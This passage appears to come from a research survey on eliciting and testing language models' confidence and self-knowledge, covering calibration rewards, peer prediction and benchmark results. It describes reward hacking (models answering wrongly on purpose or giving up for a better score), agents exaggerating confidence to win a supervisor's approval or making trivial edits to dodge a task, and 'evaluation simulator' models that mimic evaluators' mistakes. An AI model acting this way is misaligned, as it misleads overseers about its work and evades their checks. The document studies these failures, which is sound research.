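| HotpotQA: ECE | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Other tasks: accuracy | 53.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other tasks: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Other tasks: Brier score | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Other tasks: ECE | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone was almost always near 100% confident, so its Brier score and ECE both equalled its error rate. Training with RLCR instead lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point and removed most of the calibration error.

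Most of that improvement didn't require knowledge about individual questions. A model with RLCR's accuracy could have reached a Brier score of 0.235 by always stating 62%. RLCR's 0.21 is only slightly better, and its AUROC of 0.69 likewise indicates a modest ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The results on other tasks are stronger evidence of self-knowledge in one respect, because the model wasn't trained on those tasks and so couldn't have learned its average accuracy on them. Its AUROC hardly fell there, but its calibration error rose to 21 points.

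When Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 mathematics problems instead, RLCR again barely changed accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier had the same ECE but ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. In repeats on HotpotQA with two other models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 and from 0.36 to 0.23 respectively, but AUROC reached only 0.58 in both.

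Another experiment applied the Brier reward only to the part of the response that follows the answer, so that the reward couldn't directly change how the model answered. This prevented the collapse to zero accuracy, but AUROC (0.53) and ECE (0.08) were both worse than under RLCR.

### Rewards that permit deliberate mistakes

A reward that favours wrong answers in theory doesn't always produce them in training. Damani and colleagues trained a model with the logarithmic version of the reward on a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then predicted the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence, and soon did so almost every time. A model trained with the Brier version kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. But on HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign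 of this collapse.

Tan and colleagues found such a collapse on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA questions with two randomly chosen paragraphs missing, and divided the test questions by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
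| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty violates the condition, because the difference in penalties can then reach 2. The expected reward for an answer with probability p of being right becomes 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. As expected, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones. The trained model sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

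The loss of accuracy depended on the dataset. On the original HotpotQA, where the model was right about 65% of the time, neither faulty reward reduced accuracy by more than about one point. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the model solved about half the time or less, both reduced accuracy to nearly zero, even on the easier problems. A model that couldn't tell which problems it would solve would behave like this, because giving up on every problem yields a higher average reward than attempting them all when average accuracy is below the break-even point.

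Satisfying the condition doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. One of the sound rewards, which penalizes overconfidence especially heavily, reduced accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%.

### Confidence that stays on a few values

The joint reward determines which report is best, but reinforcement learning can strengthen only reports that the model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three models before any such training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the models mostly gave one of a few high values whether they were right or wrong.

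When one of these models, Qwen3-8B, was trained with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. It still reported few different confidence values for each question. Training had mainly changed how often it reported each of its usual values, until its confidence matched its accuracy on average.

Their explanation is that training changes a model's tendency to state a value in proportion to how often the model already states that value. If one value makes up a share 1 − ε of a model's reports in some situation, the gradients for all values total at most 2ε. For a share of 99%, that limit is 0.02. A model that nearly always states 95% therefore learns very slowly that 40% would have earned a higher score.

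To fix this, they first finetuned the model on its own responses, replacing each stated confidence with a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question over 50 attempts and the result of the attempt being trained on (1 if correct, 0 if not). They used every target value equally often, so that the model started reinforcement learning already reporting a full range of confidences. Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, the untrained model's AUROC was 0.72, RLCR alone raised it to 0.82, and adding this step raised it to 0.86. The step also lowered RLCR's ECE from 0.14 to 0.09, and it improved both measures for the four other training methods they tried.

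*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for RLCR in a comparison that started from a model that already wrote long chains of reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the RLCR-trained model answered 37.6% correctly, against 47.6% after training on correctness alone. Its ECE was 0.56, all from overconfidence, so its stated confidence averaged about 94%. Changing the weight of the Brier penalty traded accuracy against calibration, and no weight consistently improved both. The paper's own method had much lower calibration errors, but it took its confidence from a small network that reads the model's activations, so those figures are not directly comparable with results for the confidence a model states.

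### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can state its confidence before it starts reasoning or after it has answered, and the two are estimates of different things. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to give both. They scored the first against the model's success rate over several attempts at the same question, and the second against whether the particular answer it gave was right. They also kept a reward for correctness, to prevent the models from answering wrongly on purpose.

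The first report collapsed to a few values early in training and never recovered. All attempts at a question share the same success rate, so if the model also states nearly the same confidence each time, the rewards hardly differ and the model learns little from them. Finlay and colleagues avoided this by training this report without the other confidence and correctness rewards for the first 400 of 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model, and for the first 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter one.

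On held-out mathematics problems, the smaller model's final report had an AUROC of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.028, compared with an ECE of 0.059 for the best single-report method. The final report also reflected the model's reasoning. On question sets unlike its training data, the model's confidence on average rose by 5 points between the two reports when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

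Training with one of the comparison methods led to a degenerate solution. The larger model, trained to state its confidence only before reasoning, had an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508, so its reports contained almost no information about which answers were correct. Its accuracy was 82.8%, and always stating that figure would have given a Brier score of 0.142, nearly the same as its actual score of 0.143. An evaluator choosing by ECE would still have preferred this model to RLCR, which had a slightly worse ECE of 0.029 but a much better AUROC of 0.81 and a better Brier score of 0.110.

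Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets. Results on the training domain were mixed, but ECE was worse for both model sizes on three other question sets. The swap changes which report is best only after answering, when a model scored against its average success should ignore signs that this particular answer is wrong. Before reasoning, the best report under squared error is the model's chance of success, whether the target is one result or an average of many.

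### When confidence earns approval

A model's confidence may also determine what it is allowed to do. For example, a supervising system might approve a coding agent's change only if the agent reports more than 80% confidence that the change will work. If approval benefits the agent, it may do better by reporting a confidence that differs from what it believes.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) models this by adding a reward for approval to a proper score. Suppose the agent loses the squared error of its report and gains 0.01 if the supervisor approves, which requires a report of at least 80%. An agent with a true belief of 75% loses an extra 0.0025 on average by reporting 80%, but the approval more than makes up for it. The same is true for any belief between 70% and 80%, so all such agents report exactly 80%. If the chance of approval instead rises smoothly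 with reported confidence, the best report exceeds the true belief by about half the product of the approval reward and the slope of that rise.

Detecting this kind of exaggeration takes many answers. By a bound that Lovén and colleagues use, about 600 answers at a given stated confidence are enough to detect an exaggeration of ten percentage points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of a miss.

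The supervisor can compensate by raising the threshold. If it is set at 90%, agents with beliefs between 80% and 90% report 90%, while those below 80% don't exaggerate that far because the scoring penalty would outweigh the value of approval. The supervisor then approves exactly the actions it wanted to approve, although many of the reports are false. This stops working if approval is worth more than 0.04, because the threshold would have to be above 100%.

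Lovén and colleagues use this model to prove a trilemma. If some of the most useful actions have a chance of success below the threshold, an agent cannot always choose the most useful action, always report its true chance of success, and always get approval. An honest report on such an action falls below the threshold, so the supervisor is more likely to refuse than to approve. With a fixed threshold, the agent can achieve any two of the three by accepting refusals, exaggerating the chance of success, or choosing a safer action that it can honestly say will probably work.

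This part of the argument is nearly true by definition. The supervisor set the threshold to stop actions that will probably fail, so an honest agent that doesn't get approval for them is behaving as intended. Lovén and colleagues themselves describe the result as a trade-off rather than a catastrophic failure. The part about the incentive to exaggerate is more informative, and it depends on further premises.

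One premise of the trilemma is that calibration means reporting the true probability of success for each action. If calibration only means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, the trilemma disappears whenever the agent's average success rate is above the approval threshold. Lovén and colleagues point out that the agent can then report that average every time and always get approval. They reject this definition because such a report gives the supervisor no information about the particular action.

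A more doubtful premise is that approval never lowers the agent's reward. In their model, an approved action earns a reward between 0 and 1, however likely it is to fail. Suppose instead that an approved action earns one point if it succeeds and loses four if it fails, which is Kalai and colleagues' penalty for a threshold of 80%. If the agent believes the action is 75% likely to succeed, its expected reward from approval is -0.25 points. At 90%, it is 0.5 points. The agent now benefits from approval exactly when the supervisor wants to give it. When this reward is added to the Brier score, the honest report is still the single best one, by the same reasoning as in Tan and colleagues' averages over thresholds.

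A developer who controls the training reward can therefore remove the incentive to exaggerate by penalising failures. The developer can't do this if failures go unnoticed, or if the reward comes from people who prefer confident, finished-looking work, so the formulas for exaggeration still apply in those cases. Lovén and colleagues report that 540 configurations of an experiment supported their predictions. The experiment selected the best-scoring of several sampled responses, so it is more direct evidence of what selection on such a reward favours than of what a trained agent would do.

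Their formulas also treat the action as fixed. In practice, an agent asked to restructure a program might make one trivial edit and honestly report 95% confidence. The confidence would be accurate and the supervisor would approve, but the agent would have avoided the task. A model does much the same when it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong.

Lovén and colleagues suggest having a separate critic, which isn't rewarded for approving actions, state the confidence. The critic must have as much information about an action's chances of success as the agent does, and the share of risky actions it wrongly approves grows in proportion to the size of its errors. A critic can make oversight more reliable, but if it is a different model, its accuracy isn't evidence that the agent can estimate its own chances of success.

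## Which parts of self-knowledge can no ordinary score elicit?

A strictly proper score can elicit the probability a model assigns to an outcome. But if only one outcome is observed per question, no score can elicit how much the model knows about that probability. Scores also need an observable outcome, and many questions about a model's internal states don't have one.

### Two kinds of 50%

Suppose we tell a model that a coin is fair and ask for the probability of heads. It should report 50%. It should also report 50% if we tell it only that the coin has either two heads or two tails. The fair coin's uncertainty comes from the toss, and no further information about the coin would reduce it. Looking at the trick coin would remove the uncertainty, which comes entirely from the model's ignorance. Researchers call uncertainty from chance aleatoric and uncertainty from ignorance epistemic.

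A model's confidence in its own answers is ambiguous in the same way. In the ten-question example, a report of 60% could mean that the model answers this question correctly in six attempts out of ten. It could also mean that the model can't tell whether the question is an easy one, which it gets right 90% of the time, or a hard one, which it gets right 30% of the time.

A second-order report would show the difference, because the model gives a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability. The honest report puts all its weight on 50% for the fair coin, and half on 0% and half on 100% for the trick coin. A model that knows nothing about a coin's bias might spread its weight evenly from 0% to 100%, though all three reports average 50%.

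A single toss cannot separate them. Let L(R, heads) be the penalty for report R if the coin lands heads, and L(R, tails) the penalty if it lands tails. A model whose belief averages m expects to pay

m × L(R, heads) + (1 − m) × L(R, tails)

The spread of the belief does not appear in this formula, so any given report has the same expected penalty under all three beliefs, and the same report is best for all three. Using a thousand different coins, each tossed once, doesn't help either, because a thousand fair coins and a thousand randomly chosen trick coins both give about half heads, in no particular order.

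### Losses for second-order reports

Several machine-learning methods nonetheless train models on one outcome per case to give second-order reports, which are distributions over chances. According to Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), a good loss (a penalty to minimise) should produce reports that are correct, meaning they give high probability to the true chance, and faithful, meaning they express how uncertain the model is. Faithfulness is hard to check because a distribution over chances describes only the model's beliefs. A coin has one fixed chance of landing heads, so there is no true distribution to compare the report with.

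One common loss applies an ordinary penalty, such as squared error, to each probability in the report and takes the weighted average. If the report averages m and the outcome is y (1 or 0), this gives

average penalty = (m − y)² + variance of the report

Any spread therefore adds to the penalty. For the trick coin, the honest report gets a penalty of 0.5, while putting all the weight on 50% gets only 0.25. The same happens with every convex loss because, by Jensen's inequality, the loss at the average is never greater than the average loss. A model that has seen seven heads in ten tosses does best by claiming to be certain that the chance of heads is 70%, just as it would after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses.

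Some methods counteract this by penalising reports that differ from an even spread. The amount of spread then depends on the weight the developer gives that penalty. Bengs and colleagues warn that such a loss can impose uncertainty on a model instead of revealing it.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) then looked for a general result by defining proper scores for second-order reports. They argued that no loss in two broad classes is proper. The first class contains nearly continuous losses that always favour the report with the higher average probability for what happened. The second contains losses that meet a technical condition and sometimes favour a report with a lower average probability, for example because they strongly penalise concentrated reports. They acknowledged that these classes did not cover every possible loss and concluded only that there "seems to be" no suitable one.

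For the nearly continuous losses, their theorem is slightly too strong. Squared error applied to the report's average belongs to this class and is proper, because an honest report always minimises the expected loss. But it is not strictly proper, because it ignores the report's spread. A tester needs strict propriety, and the formula for the coin rules that out for every loss that uses one outcome per question.

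This result concerns incentives, so a model might still estimate its own uncertainty accurately and report it. A model can also calculate a spread from a prior, a probability distribution set before it sees the data. Bengs and colleagues think learning at this level requires a prior, but the reported uncertainty then depends partly on that prior.

Calibration tests have the same limit. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among all cases with the same second-order report, the frequency of the outcome equals the report's average. A model would fail this test if the outcome occurred 60% of the time when it gave narrow reports centered on 50%, and 40% of the time when it gave wide ones. But the condition constrains only the average. Hoarau proves that when it holds, the spread adds no information about the outcome beyond the average. A model with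 calibrated averages could therefore attach the same invented spread to every report and pass.

### Predicting pairs

A second toss of the same coin makes the difference visible. A fair coin lands heads twice with probability 0.25, while the trick coin does so with probability 0.5. In general, if the model's belief about the chance of heads has average m, then

probability of two heads = m² + variance of the belief

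The evaluator can ask for the probability of heads and the probability of two heads, grade each with the Brier score, and calculate the variance from the two answers. This applies the earlier method of scoring against two samples to the model's uncertainty about a probability.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, built a training method on this idea. Their model predicts two independent answers to the same question, and is shown the first before it predicts the second. They compare the model to a student who copies from a neighbour, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the material. If seeing a coin land heads once raises the predicted chance of heads on the next toss from m to m′, the variance is m(m′ − m).

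In the ten-question example, a model that can't tell easy questions from hard ones reports 60%. Its chance of succeeding twice on the same randomly chosen question is (0.9² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.45, so after one success it should raise its estimate to 0.45/0.6, or 75%. Multiplying the original estimate by the increase gives the variance in its chance of success across questions, 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, which equals the resolution the model loses by treating all the questions alike. A model that can tell them apart reports 90% or 30% and doesn't change its estimate after a success.

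The ignorant model could pretend to know that its success rate is exactly 60% on every question. It would then have to report a 36% chance of two successes instead of 45%, which would add 0.09², or 0.0081, to its Brier penalty. This difference is so small that an evaluator would need about 320 pairs to distinguish a rate of 36% from one of 45% with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

Johnson and colleagues proved that if a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, the variance equals the squared gap between its stated probability and the true one, averaged over the cases it doesn't distinguish. This limits how often the gap can be large. With a variance of 0.0005, for example, the true probability is ten or more percentage points away from the stated one in at most 5% of those cases.

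They tested the method on images that had each been labelled by more than 50 people. The model had to predict what share of people chose each label, so it needed to distinguish images that people found ambiguous from images it had not learned to recognise. A harder version added categories and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares each method's estimate of its own squared error with the actual error, summed over categories.

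| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Single network with a standard uncertainty estimate | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Same type of network, trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The eight networks' error nearly tripled on the harder version, but they disagreed with each other no more than on the easier one. Only the network trained on pairs estimated its error accurately on both versions.

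Free text was harder. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of π. They measured its confidence in a statement by dividing the probability it gave the statement by the probability it gave the same statement after seeing it as another answer. If the model already knows the answer, seeing it doesn't change the probability, so the ratio is 1. The share of false statements was usually slightly below the limit that this ratio predicts. But some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed statements had ratios of around 10,000 or more.

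### When a test can supply pairs

The two outcomes must be independent draws for the same question. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to numerical outcomes and shows that if the evaluator records one outcome and uses it twice, the method measures total uncertainty without separating chance from ignorance. Every pair then matches, so the calculation gives a variance of 0.25 for both the fair coin and the trick coin.

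An evaluator can obtain pairs of answers to the same question by rerunning the model, both for self-predictions and for the model's chance of success over repeated attempts. If the model always gives the same reply, its true rate is 0 or 1, and any uncertainty it has about that reply is ignorance. Pairs can also come from two experts who answer an ambiguous question independently.

Grading the same answer twice does not produce a pair of independent results, because the verdict will be the same. An evaluator also cannot rerun a historical event to find out whether a model's 50% estimate reflected chance or ignorance.

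A pair of outcomes reveals only the average and variance of a belief. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the approach to k outcomes per question, which reveal more about the belief's shape. The data required grows with the number of possible answers raised to the power k, which for four possible answers is 16 with pairs and 1,024 with five outcomes.

### Answers that nobody can check

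If a model says it considered two answers before choosing one, the evaluator may have no outcome to compare with the report. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the similar problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", or how to train an AI system to report what it knows about things its developers cannot observe.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that a large class of training methods cannot guarantee success. In one of their examples, a model judges whether computer programs are correct and a human engineer evaluates its judgments. An honest model gives the answer it considers most likely. An "evaluation simulator" gives the answer that the engineer would consider most likely. The proof has four main premises:

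1. Feedback depends only on the model's behaviour and on things the developers can observe, so they cannot reward the model's beliefs directly.
2. The evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess, and this guess is always right during training.
3. In some situation outside training, the evaluator's best guess is wrong. For example, a program might have a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.
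4. The training method is indifferent between models that perform perfectly in training, so for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

A sufficiently capable honest model and an evaluation simulator give the same answers throughout training, so they earn the same reward. They differ only on the program with the subtle flaw, which was never used in training. The method may produce any model with a perfect training record, including the simulator.

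The theorem gives no probability for this outcome. But Friedl and colleagues also proved a stronger result. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator, because repeating those mistakes earns more reward than answering honestly.

A strictly proper score does not avoid the problem. It makes honest reporting the best strategy for a reporter who wants a high score on the current question, but Friedl and colleagues ask what a trained model will do later, when its answers no longer earn any reward.

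### Which premise to deny

The most doubtful premise is that training does not favour some solutions over others. Real training methods do, and an honest model does not need to predict an evaluator's mistakes. But a designer who relies on this needs evidence that training favours honesty, since a model trained on human writing may easily predict what a human would believe.

A designer can also use evidence other than behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to provide feedback. An experimenter can also create a known internal state in a model and ask the model about it, as a later section describes.

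The premise about the evaluator's mistakes doesn't hold if the test contains only questions whose outcomes the evaluator can record reliably. Tests of stated confidence and self-prediction can meet this condition, but a model that does well on them may still be dishonest about its internal states.

A tester can sometimes detect a simulator by training a model on a weak evaluator's correct judgments, then testing it on questions that the evaluator gets wrong but the tester can answer. A model that repeats the evaluator's mistakes fails the test, but one that answers correctly may be either honest or simulating the tester.

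Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. This is a strong assumption for questions about internal states. If a model is asked whether it "hesitated", the word may not correspond to anything definite inside the model, in which case their definition of honesty doesn't apply.

### Scoring reports against other reports

Honest reports about the same thing tend to be related, so an evaluator without an answer key can still compare reports with each other. This approach is called peer prediction.

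Suppose an evaluator gives copies of a model the same tasks and asks each copy, for each task, whether it considered more than one answer. On half the tasks, 80% of copies would honestly say "yes", and on the other half only 20% would. If the evaluator gives two copies one point each when their answers match, honest copies average 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 points. Copies that always say "no" get the full point every time, so they score higher than honest copies even though their answers reveal nothing about what they considered.

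Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, doesn't pay for agreement as such. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used it to train a language model, with several responses to one question as the group. An answer earns

ln(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share)

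where the average is a geometric mean. Respondents also pay a penalty for inaccurate predictions. An answer does well if it is more common than the group predicted. This can favour honesty because respondents who would honestly say "yes" have reason to think that "yes" is common, while those who would say "no" tend to underestimate it.

In the example, a copy that would honestly say "yes" should predict that 68% of the others will too, and one that would say "no" should predict 32%. If eight of ten copies say "yes", each of them scores 0.28 and each of the other two scores −1.11. These scores sum to zero, as they do with the standard weighting whatever the respondents report. The honest copies average 0.13 for their answers, but the penalties for their predictions cancel this. If all ten say "no" and predict that everyone will, each scores zero, which is also the honest copies' average.

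The guarantee that no respondent gains by being dishonest also requires a large group. Suppose all ten copies predict that only 1% will say "yes", and nine say "no". The tenth copy scores about 2.2 by saying "yes", whether or not that is true.

### Making the empty answer unprofitable

In what economists call an uninformative equilibrium, everyone gives the same empty answer and nobody can gain by changing alone. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a long-standing concern and addresses it by scoring reports across many tasks. The basic idea is to take the rate at which reports match on the same task and subtract the rate at which they match on different tasks. Copies that always say "no" match equally often in both cases, so they score zero.

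*More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) describes a related approach that rewards mutual information, a measure of how much one report helps to predict another. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies a similar score to language models. A separate "expert" model estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another's, and the score is the increase in log probability.

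| Average score | Honest copies | Every copy always says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| One point for matching | 0.68 | 1 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 0 | 0 |
| Matching on the same task minus matching on different tasks | 0.18 | 0 |
| Gain in predicting another copy's answer | 0.07 | 0 |

An empty answer can be stable even when it pays nothing. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proves this for a market in which each forecaster's payment depends on later forecasts. A forecaster who expects everyone else to give the same empty report can do no better than to give it too, even though it pays nothing to anyone but the first forecaster.

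The zero score for predicting another copy's answer also depends on the expert's probabilities reflecting that every copy says "no". If they are instead based on honest answers, one "no" raises the probability of another from 50% to 68%, so every copy scores ln(0.68/0.5), or 0.31, more than four times the honest score. Qiu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the expert's probabilities are accurate, which excludes this case. An evaluator who uses a fixed expert has to check that assumption.

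Copies can also coordinate without giving a constant answer. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) assumes that each participant uses the same strategy on every task, an assumption it describes as reasonable when tasks arrive in independent random orders. But a language model can read the task. If half the tasks are long and every copy says "yes" to those and "no" to the rest, their answers always match on the same task and match half the time on different ones. The copies score 0.5, compared with 0.18 for honest copies, without reporting anything about their internal states.

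Peer prediction has improved language models' factual answers. After Mytsyk and colleagues' training, a model changed its answer under pressure from a user 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Qiu and colleagues used a 135-million-parameter model as the expert and restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious finetuning. Both groups could confirm the improvement because they had an answer key, which they kept out of the reward.

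There is no such confirmation for reports about internal states. Copies of one model share the same training, so if it taught them a false description of how they work, their reports may still agree and predict one another well. Mytsyk and colleagues note that their method concerns what the model believes, which may be wrong.

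## What do confidence tests of current models show once empty strategies are ruled out?

Unlike reports about internal states, a model's stated confidence can be checked against whether its answers are correct. Researchers have tested it in language models since at least 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and took the probability of the reply "True" as the model's confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues credit this work, and a 2022 study by Lin, Hilton and Evans, with showing that models can express calibrated confidence if given the right prompt. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that asking chat models to state their confidence as a number often gave better calibration than reading their output probabilities. Xiong and colleagues found that the stated numbers were often too high, though less so in more capable models.

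These studies mostly judged confidence by its calibration or by how well it correlated with being right. A model can be perfectly calibrated by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, so good calibration in the early studies doesn't show how much the models knew about individual questions.

### Two baselines for ConfidenceBench

*ConfidenceBench* tested 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 on 200 questions, asking each model every question three times. The questions are private, to keep them out of training data, and fall into four equal groups: spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, word lookup in well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. The prompt defines a confidence of 100 as certain, 50 as a coin flip, and 25 as a random guess among the four options.

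Five models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) had a worse Brier score than the 0.1875 that a random guesser gets by always stating 25% confidence. But this comparison favors the guesser, because it is wrong three times in four and its failures are easy to predict. The fairer baseline, introduced earlier, is the score each model would get by always stating its own overall accuracy.

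| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
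| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Twelve of the 15 models beat this second baseline, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not beaten the first. Of the other three, Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than a constant report, Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. The two leading models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, have the same Brier score, but Claude Opus 4.6 improved on its constant report by twice as much.

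A model can beat this baseline without knowing anything about individual questions, because some groups of questions are harder than others. The human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got 92% of the spatial puzzles right, 88% of the arithmetic, 56% of the word lookups and 28% of the unknowable questions. Someone with these success rates who stated only the average for each group would score 0.157, halfway between the 0.208 for a constant report and the volunteer's actual 0.105. The same calculation for each model would show how much of its score comes from recognising the type of question.

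Refusals complicate the scores of some models. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer to 18.7% of the questions, and many refusals on the benchmark were models declining to reproduce copyrighted text. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, so a model that refused every question would on average match their baseline of 0.1875.

Three of four newer models beat a similar baseline when they forecast events instead of their own success. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked the four models how likely late-stage cancer trials were to be completed. Always stating the base rate gives a Brier score of 0.193 on these trials, while GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini scored between 0.101 and 0.130. DeepSeek, which answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, scored 0.223. Rescaling its forecasts improved this to 0.148, so they did contain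 information about which trials would be completed. But in a smaller sample, DeepSeek's forecast jumped between 0 and 100 from one run to another for about a fifth of the trials, so any ranking based on a single run is unreliable.

### Do the numbers behave like probabilities?

Evaluators can also compare a model's confidences with each other. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, proposes a set of measures called C1, which adds several consistency rules to calibration and AUROC. Under these rules, a model's confidences in competing answers to the same question should add up to 1, and rewording the question shouldn't change those confidences.

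Two more rules apply to two-step questions, such as "In which country was the author of *Dracula* born?" The product rule is that confidence in the final answer should equal confidence that Bram Stoker is the author times confidence about where he was born. The entailment rule is that confidence on the easier question "In which country was Bram Stoker born?" should be at least as high as on the two-step question.

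They applied these rules to confidence obtained in three ways from Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model. The third way was to sample 16 answers to each question and use the share that agreed with a given answer as the confidence in it. The table gives results on 1,500 factual questions, with calibration error measured as the root mean square gap between confidence and accuracy over 20 bins.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
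|---|---|---|
| Number the model states | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| Probability of replying "True" when asked to check the answer | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Agreement among 16 sampled answers | 0.251 | 0.825 |

The model's answers varied more when they were wrong, but its stated confidence barely reflected this. Anyone who runs the model 16 times can count the matching answers, so agreement among samples is not itself evidence of self-knowledge.

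On 31.0% of the two-step questions, agreement was lower for the easier version than for the full question. In smaller samples from five other models, the rate ranged from 14% to 40%, with standard errors of about seven to nine points. Matta and colleagues take such cases as evidence that either the model's beliefs are incoherent or its sampled answers don't reflect them.

Some of the violations may have more innocent explanations. For example, a model that wrongly attributes a book to a famous English novelist might be confident that the book's author was born in England. If the easier question names the real author, whom the model has little information about, lower confidence is reasonable. Sampling also adds noise. If a model's true rate of agreement were 70% on both versions, 16 samples of each would show a lower rate on the easier one about four times in ten. But Matta and colleagues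 report that many of the drops were substantial, which noise alone would not explain.

The near-certain confidences from the other two methods broke the entailment rule only 4.9% of the time, but this doesn't mean that they were more coherent. A model that always states 100%, or always states 0%, satisfies the product rule automatically, because 1 × 1 = 1 and 0 × 0 = 0. It also never states less confidence on an easier question, and rewording a question never changes its confidence.

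The rule about competing answers does catch this strategy. Over 16 attempts, the model often gave several different answers and stated nearly 100% confidence in each, so the sum of its confidences differed from 1 by about 5 on average. Confidence measured by agreement among samples always satisfies this rule, because the shares of samples giving each answer add up to 1. But a model that gave the same answer on every attempt, however the question was worded, would have 100% agreement on every question and satisfy all the consistency rules, even if most of its answers were wrong.

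The calibration part of C1 also has a degenerate solution, in which a model answers every question wrong and states 0% confidence each time. LLaMA-3.2-3B seems to have reached it by accident in a rerun on 200 questions, where it answered nothing correctly and its stated confidence had a calibration error of exactly zero. The same rerun compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a version trained further on human preferences. With the further training, the agreement-based calibration error improved from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is chance level.

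### Passing a question to a teammate

A model's stated confidence may imitate what people write about similar questions. To avoid this problem, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) infers confidence from a model's choices. The idea comes from research on animals, which cannot state a probability but can decline a trial when they are unsure.

In his Delegate Game, a model and a simulated teammate try to get as many questions right as they can together. The prompt lists 50 earlier questions with the model's own answers. It shows which questions the teammate got right, but not which ones the model did. For each new question, the model either answers or passes it to the teammate.

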